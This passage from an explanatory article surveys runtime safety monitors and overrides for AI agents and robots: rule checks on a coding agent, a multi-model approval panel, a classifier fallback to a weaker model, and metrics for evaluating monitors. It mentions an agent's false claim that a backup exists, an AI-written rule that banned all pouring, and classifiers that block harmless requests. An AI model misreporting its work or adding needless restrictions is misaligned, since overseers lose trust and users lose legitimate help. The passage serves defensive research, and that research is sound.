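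Wang and colleagues first tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs code, using 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. Of the other 89 programs, 58 belonged to two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the programs, which matches the paper's claim of over 90%. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

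The second test used a simulated household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, and with rules it carried out none. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules came from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results don't show how well they would handle a hazard nobody had described. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole task took 10 to 25 seconds.

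The quality of the rules matters more than the speed of the check. One hand-written rule allowed the robot to pour liquid only onto listed objects, such as houseplants, and prevented 96 dangerous tasks by itself. A rule that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the same purpose banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant.

*NOMOS* (2026), which describes a later system that turns a company's written policies into automatic checks, warns that an override with no judgement of its own will enforce any mistake in them exactly as written. The system's checks use only facts from real tool results and the user's messages, never the agent's own claims, so in the database example the agent's statement that a backup exists would not count. Each check takes microseconds, whereas having a second model read the whole conversation before every change made simulations in the same study take 74%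 longer.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that overriding an agent with fixed checks can raise task success, because some forbidden calls silently corrupt records and make the task impossible to finish. *Sapien* (2026) describes an override that blocks an action and returns the refusal to the agent, so that the agent can correct itself and the user doesn't have to answer a question.

### A panel of models as the gate

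Fixed rules would have missed the mistake about the "active" backups, because the harm depended on what the folder contained. Semantic Quorum Assurance, a design by He and Yu, has a panel of language models judge such changes. The agent cannot change the cloud system directly. It submits the proposed change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards, and a record of the evidence it used.

The panel members can read this material but can't change anything. They have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and run on different models. A separate gate carries out the change only if the weighted approvals reach a threshold and no critical reviewer confidently objects. An approval expires if the relevant part of the system changes before the gate acts on it.

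The size of the panel and the strictness of the threshold depend on a consequence score,

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*₀)(1 − η*U*), where *R*₀ = max(*BP*, γ*I*, λ*D*).

Here *B* is how much of the system the change affects, *P* the level of privilege it needs, *I* its irreversibility, *D* the sensitivity of the data and *U* the uncertainty due to old or missing evidence. These variables and the designer's weights γ, λ and η all range from 0 to 1.

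Suppose that deleting the shop's old database has *B* = 0.1, *P* = 0.5, *I* = 1, *D* = 0.6 and *U* = 0.5, with γ = λ = 0.9 and η = 0.4. The three terms in *R*₀ are 0.05, 0.9 and 0.54, so *R*₀ is 0.9 and *R* is 0.92. Averaging the three terms would give only 0.50, even though nobody can undo the deletion. If the agent made the database read-only instead, *I* would be 0 and *R* would fall to 0.63.

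He and Yu tested the gate on invented changes to cloud systems, many of them modelled on known types of incident.

| Check | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| Agent reviews its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel using one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Panel using different models | 0.3% | 3.1% |

A panel built from a single model was no better than the agent's review of its own work, probably because its members tended to make the same mistakes. In He and Yu's simulation, a diverse panel whose errors always coincided approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

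The 0.3% corresponds to about two approvals in 600 trials, with 120 unsafe changes tested five times each. The main results also leave out ambiguous changes, where the evidence was too incomplete for a clear label. Real agents will often propose such changes, so the error rate in practice could be much higher.

The median delay ranged from 1.45 seconds for a panel of two to 4.12 seconds for a panel of seven. That is short enough for a database migration but too long for decisions that a system makes many times a second. When the gate rejects a change, the system stays as it is. Because that can be harmful in an emergency, He and Yu recommend a separate route that lets staff act without the panel, with strong identity checks and a review afterwards.

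### Handing the request to a weaker model

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a fallback that works like the Simplex architecture. Separate AI classifiers act as the monitor. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the system notifies the user. Anthropic considers this a far better experience than a refusal.

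Opus 4.8 offers protection because its weaker abilities would be less useful to an attacker, whereas a Simplex backup is a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. The classifiers mainly guard against misuse by people, so they might not stop an agent from deleting the wrong database.

Anthropic deliberately made the override conservative and reported that the fallback activated in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. An updated classifier at the end of June flagged more harmless coding requests than before.

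In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users therefore get the stronger model more often, but this is an improvement only if the classifiers still catch the dangerous requests.

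## Measuring safety and performance together

Engineers need several measures from the same runs to tell whether one arbitration rule is better than another, because no single measure is enough. For example, a fall in interventions, like the one in Fable 5's biology fallbacks, doesn't by itself show that an override has improved.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of runs that break a safety rule | A car that always brakes has no collisions |
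| Severity | Size of the worst violation, such as impact speed | The average rises if an override prevents only mild collisions |
| Task return | Total reward, or share of tasks completed | It may include runs that broke a rule |
| Policy's share of control | Share of steps without an intervention | It is high if the monitor is blind |
| Intervention size | Σ‖executed action − proposed action‖² over a run | It depends on units and on the length of the run |
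| Closeness to danger | Time or distance to spare when the override acts | A late intervention may be well timed or lucky |
| Volume of the safe set | Share of states that the override accepts as safe | It counts states that the machine never visits |

### Good scores for bad reasons

In the simulated tests of *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), a collision didn't end the run, so a robot arm could reach its goal by passing through a pillar. Task success stayed near 100% even when a policy collided in 80% of runs. The paper therefore also reports the share of runs that reach the goal without a collision.

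*LBA-CBF* (2026) reports the opposite failure. One of the filters it compares avoided all ten obstacles in every run but never reached the goal. Several others succeeded in every run, so the paper also compares the total size of their interventions. Because that total depends on the route, the comparison uses only the 13 starting points from which every method that ever succeeded finished safely. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes the hardest starting points.

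Measured safety also depends on how a violation is defined. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) counts a collision when a hazardous object moves by more than 1 mm. It also reports a recount from replays of recorded runs, using a 10 mm limit, to check whether slight touches drove the results.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) defines the intervention rate as the share of steps at which the filter overrides the policy, averaged over runs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) recommends reporting such rates with the monitor's specification and calibration data, because changing the threshold can change the rate even when the policy stays the same.

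An override with inaccurate measurements can intervene less often while letting more hazards through. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot arm that carries conductive objects past a battery. An object that comes within 20 mm of both terminals counts as a hazard, because it could cause a short circuit. With exact measurements, one override intervened on 1.7% of steps, and 1.6% of runs had a hazard. When the override misjudged the object's size, typically by about 10 mm, it intervened on 1.5% of steps, but 12% of runs had a hazard.

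Counting interventions also ignores how long they last. In Jäger and colleagues' tests on the tightest curve, the slower backup intervened twice when the monitor predicted one control period ahead, for an average of 24.5 seconds each time, and the robot strayed more than 11 m from its path. When the monitor predicted 15 periods ahead, the backup intervened eight times, for an average of 2.8 seconds, and the robot stayed within 0.55 m of its path.

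The volume of the safe set depends on which states the engineer includes. For the car at speeds from 0 to 2 m/s and distances up to 4 m, full braking can prevent a collision from 83% of states, and the gentler backup, which brakes at 0.5 m/s², can do so from 67%. If the engineer includes distances up to 40 m, the figures become 98% and 97%, and the two backups look almost the same.

### From accurate alarms to fewer accidents

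Developers often test a monitor on separate images or steps. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, instead compare what happens to the whole system afterwards. They use three averages:

- safety gain = safety score with the monitor − safety score without it
- residual hazard = safety score with perfect perception − safety score with the monitor
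- availability cost = task score without the monitor − task score with it

One study tested a monitor for a simulated car whose network detects pedestrians. Over 53 runs with different image faults, the monitor looked good when judged image by image. It caught errors in 18.7% of images, missed them in 6.0% and raised false alarms in 6.5%. It did much worse when judged by accidents. Without the monitor, about 15% of the runs ended in an accident. The monitor prevented only half of these and reduced the car's availability by 80%.

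Part of the difference arises because a single alarm stopped the simulated car for the rest of the run. An override that let the car drive on would have lost less time. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) returns to simpler proportions, such as the share of dangerous images that the monitor rejects. These are easier to calculate, but they don't measure how an alarm affects the rest of the trip.

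Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when danger is rare. Suppose danger arises once in 100,000 steps, and the monitor catches 99% of it and raises false alarms on 0.1% of safe steps. Ten million steps then include about 100 dangerous ones, of which the monitor catches 99. It also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so the share of its alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 1%.

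On a test set with equal numbers of safe and dangerous steps, 99.9% of the same monitor's alarms would be real, compared with 1% in deployment. Detecting every dangerous step would barely raise that 1%. To make half of the alarms in deployment real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to 0.001%.

At ten steps a second, this monitor would raise a false alarm every 100 seconds on average, while real danger would arise about every 2.8 hours. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm or disruption an intervention causes. A 1% chance of harm exceeds the earlier threshold of 1 in 800, so it justifies intervening. False alarms also tend to come in bursts, so 10,000 flagged steps may amount to far fewer interruptions.

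### A fair comparison

A sound study tests the policy alone, the backup alone and the two together. Wheatman, Chen and colleagues did this in *RADICS* for traffic lights at four simulated junctions. They tested a learned policy and a backup that changed the lights on a timer. One override switched to the backup when the cars' average speed fell below 4 m/s, and another also used a forecast of that speed. Partway through, traffic dropped sharply on every incoming road but one, a situation the policy handled badly. The table gives average speeds in metres per second.

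| Controller | Normal traffic | Unusual traffic | Normal again | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup alone | 5.61 | 5.90 | 5.63 | 5.65 |
| Policy alone | 6.23 | 3.42 | 5.47 | 5.53 |
| Override using current speed | 6.23 | 4.66 | 5.64 | 5.76 |
| Override using speed and forecast | 6.23 | 5.06 | 5.91 | 5.94 |

Over the whole test, both overrides beat either controller alone. But the backup did best during the unusual traffic, which took up 12% of the test, so a longer disruption could have changed the overall ranking. Wheatman and colleagues report a single simulation, which doesn't show how much the speeds vary by chance.

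Testing the policy alone also shows whether the test contains any danger. In the battery simulation's original layout, the arm without an override never brought an object within 35 mm of both terminals, so even an override that did nothing would have scored zero hazards. The team had to raise the terminals into the arm's path to create a useful test.

Each controller should run with the same random seeds and faults, so that differences in luck largely cancel out. The analysis can then focus on the runs whose outcomes differ between controllers. In one of the battery tests, a monitor that reacted only to contact turned 17 successful runs into failures and 2 failures into successes. If the monitor had no overall effect on the success rate, each of the 19 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.07% of the time.

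Comparisons also have to vary the threshold. Cao, Song and colleagues compared a monitor that rejects actions bringing the object near both terminals with one that rejects actions bringing it near either. With a margin of 5 mm, 31.2% of runs had a hazard under the first monitor and 8.0% under the second. With a margin of 20 mm for the first and 10 mm for the second, the rate was 1.6% under both, and the arm completed 42.7% and 44.3% of its tasks, respectively. The second monitor's apparent advantage came from using the same margin for both rules. In the AutoSafe comparison, the ranking on the quadruped also changed with the threshold.

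Plotting task success against the violation rate at many thresholds gives a tradeoff curve for each rule. One rule is better wherever it completes more tasks at the same violation rate. If the curves cross, the choice depends on how much risk is acceptable. Engineers should choose the threshold on one set of runs and report results from another, because the best score among many settings may be partly due to luck.

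The battery study also compared what the arm did after the both-terminals monitor rejected an action, this time with the margin fixed at 20 mm.

| Response to a rejected action | Tasks completed | Runs with a hazard | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Move away from the terminals | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Approximate smallest correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
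| First safe action on a list, nearest to the proposal first | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Retreating produced far fewer hazards than making the smallest correction, which tends to keep the object near the margin. But the margin equalled the distance at which the study counted a hazard, so even a slight overshoot by a filter working close to the margin counted as one. The team varied the margin only for retreating. A wider margin might have suited the smallest correction better, so the table doesn't show that retreating is better across the whole curve.

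### Replaying a run without the intervention

To judge whether an intervention was needed, engineers can restore the state just before it, let the proposed action through and see what happens. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026), in *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, did this for a simulated warehouse robot. When its ordinary controller gets stuck, a supervisor can make the robot wait, plan a new route or call a person. The pedestrians in the simulation move identically whenever the seed is the same, so the team could rerun each trip with one intervention removed. They labelled the intervention

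- needed, if the robot now failed or arrived more than 10 steps later
- unnecessary, if it arrived at about the same time
- harmful, if it arrived more than 10 steps sooner or succeeded where it had originally failed
- unclear, if both runs failed.

The share of interventions that were needed was 67% for a hand-written supervisor and 41% for one that had learned its rules from a language model. Most of the learned supervisor's unneeded interventions were waits behind pedestrians who would have moved on anyway. A simpler check had scored these waits as successes because the robot made progress afterwards. The percentages include interventions that only saved time, so they don't measure the share of collisions prevented.

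The answer also depends on who controls the machine after the removed intervention. An overcautious monitor blocks full acceleration when the car is 3 m from the wall and moving at 1.9 m/s. If the replay allows that one action and then applies the brakes, the car stops in time, so the block came too early. If the replay leaves the policy in charge and it keeps accelerating, the car hits the wall, so an intervention was needed at some point. A study should run both replays. Ceder and colleagues disabled the supervisor for 50 steps after the removed intervention, which sometimes removed later interventions too, so they may have overestimated the shares of interventions that were needed.

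A replay has to match the original run up to the point where it branches. The warehouse robot's controller had a time limit, so its decisions could change with the load on the computer, and the team discarded replays that diverged from the original too early. For software agents, Asif and colleagues start each branch from the same conversation history and environment snapshot. When real people are nearby, no snapshot is complete, and a simulation has to rely on assumptions about how they would have reacted. When chance affects the outcome, engineers need many replays to estimate the probability of harm.

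### What zero violations can show

A record of no violations in 1,000 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to about 0.3%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no violations is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 0.003. In general, when no violations are seen, the upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of trials.

This applies directly to each set of 1,000 simulated runs in which Jäger and colleagues' robot never broke its limit. An aircraft type would need about 3 billion flight hours without a failure for testing alone to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

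The trials also have to be independent and representative of the conditions in service. A thousand runs on one road in the same weather provide much less evidence about other roads, and the steps within a run don't count as separate trials. Small differences between good overrides are also hard to detect. Suppose one override has no violations on 1,000 seeds and another has two on the same seeds. If two equally safe overrides had different outcomes in two runs, both violations would come from the same override half the time.

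### The September 2025 Simplex evaluation

Nesti and colleagues put neural networks inside a Simplex architecture on two real machines. On each machine, one computer ran the network in one isolated software environment and the monitor and backup controller in another, so that a crash or cyberattack in the network's environment would not disable the other.

The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. The monitor used the angles and speeds to calculate an instability index, which is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which the backup is expected to recover. The backup took over when the index reached 1 and returned control when it fell below 0.1. In the published example, the network's control was moving the pole towards a fall after someone pushed it. The backup restored balance, and the network then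 resumed control.

The team also measured timing, because a late command can make the pole fall. Over 10,000 samples, the slowest complete control cycle took 3.976 milliseconds, just inside the 4-millisecond limit. The monitor checked only the current state. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee requires predicting the next one, but they left the prediction out to save time and because their estimate of the region was cautious. They report that this omission never caused a problem in their experiments.

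The second machine was a rover that drove itself along a 20-metre corridor course with two turns. As it got closer to an obstacle, the override limited its speed to 1.5 m/s and then to 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person allowed it to continue.

| Rover test | Result |
|---|---|
| Command of about 3 m/s towards a wall | Stopped before the wall |
| Normal run, network limited to 1 m/s | Finished without a safety stop |
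| Cardboard box thrown in front | Stop triggered within 100 ms |
| Simulated attack that doubled the network's speed | Override limited the speed; rover finished |

These tests show that both overrides can work on real hardware, and fast enough, but not how often they do. Nesti and colleagues report no violation rates and no runs with the monitor off or with the backup alone. In the normal run, the network could not exceed 1 m/s, so the speed limits had no effect and the rover's success came from the network. The attack test would have revealed more if the team had repeated it without the override to see whether the rover crashed.

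The team kept the side zones small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor about 2 m wide. Repeating the course with several zone sizes would have measured this tradeoff between safety and false alarms. For the pendulum, an equivalent test would apply the same series of pushes with the monitor off, then with it on at several takeover thresholds.

### Simulation, injected faults, field data and proof

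Simulation makes it easy to repeat thousands of matched runs and to replay them without an intervention, but the simulated machine can share the monitor's mistakes. Jäger and colleagues reduced this problem with a second, more realistic simulator that included wheel slip and sensor noise. In that simulator, the robot strayed up to 3.3 m when the monitor predicted one control period ahead. Predicting 10 periods ahead was enough to keep it within 1 m, but the real robot needed 15.

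Fault injection creates dangerous situations that might take years to arise naturally and shows whether the override handles them. It can't show how often those faults occur in service or how the override would handle a fault that nobody thought to inject. For example, reversing a robot's steering doesn't test how the override responds to a dirty sensor.

Field data include real faults and surroundings, and failures that the designers didn't foresee. But serious events are rare, and a log doesn't record what would have happened without the override. Logs from before and after an update may also differ because of the weather or the route. Field data are therefore most useful for estimating how often dangerous situations and interventions occur, with replay to judge the individual cases.

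A formal proof can cover every policy and every starting state in a model, which no number of trials can. Slagel, White and colleagues used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*. In one example, two drones fly towards each other along the same line, each at a speed of no more than *V*. An unspecified policy flies one of them, and the backup makes that drone accelerate sideways at *A*. The drones must stay at least *D* apart, either along the line or sideways.

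Moving sideways by *D* takes √(2*D*/*A*) seconds. If the monitor checks the gap every τ seconds, the policy may stay in control only while the gap exceeds

*D* + 2*V*(τ + √(2*D*/*A*)).

With *D* = 10 m, *V* = 10 m/s, *A* = 5 m/s² and τ = 0.5 s, the backup must take over at 60 m. Each extra tenth of a second between checks adds 2 m. The proof also requires τ to be below √(2*D*/*A*), which is 2 seconds here, and this limit gives engineers a specific requirement for the sensors.

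The proof depends on the monitor running on time, the backup working as modelled and neither drone exceeding its speed limit. Testing can then focus on those assumptions, for example by measuring the longest delay between checks and the weakest sideways acceleration with a low battery or in a crosswind.
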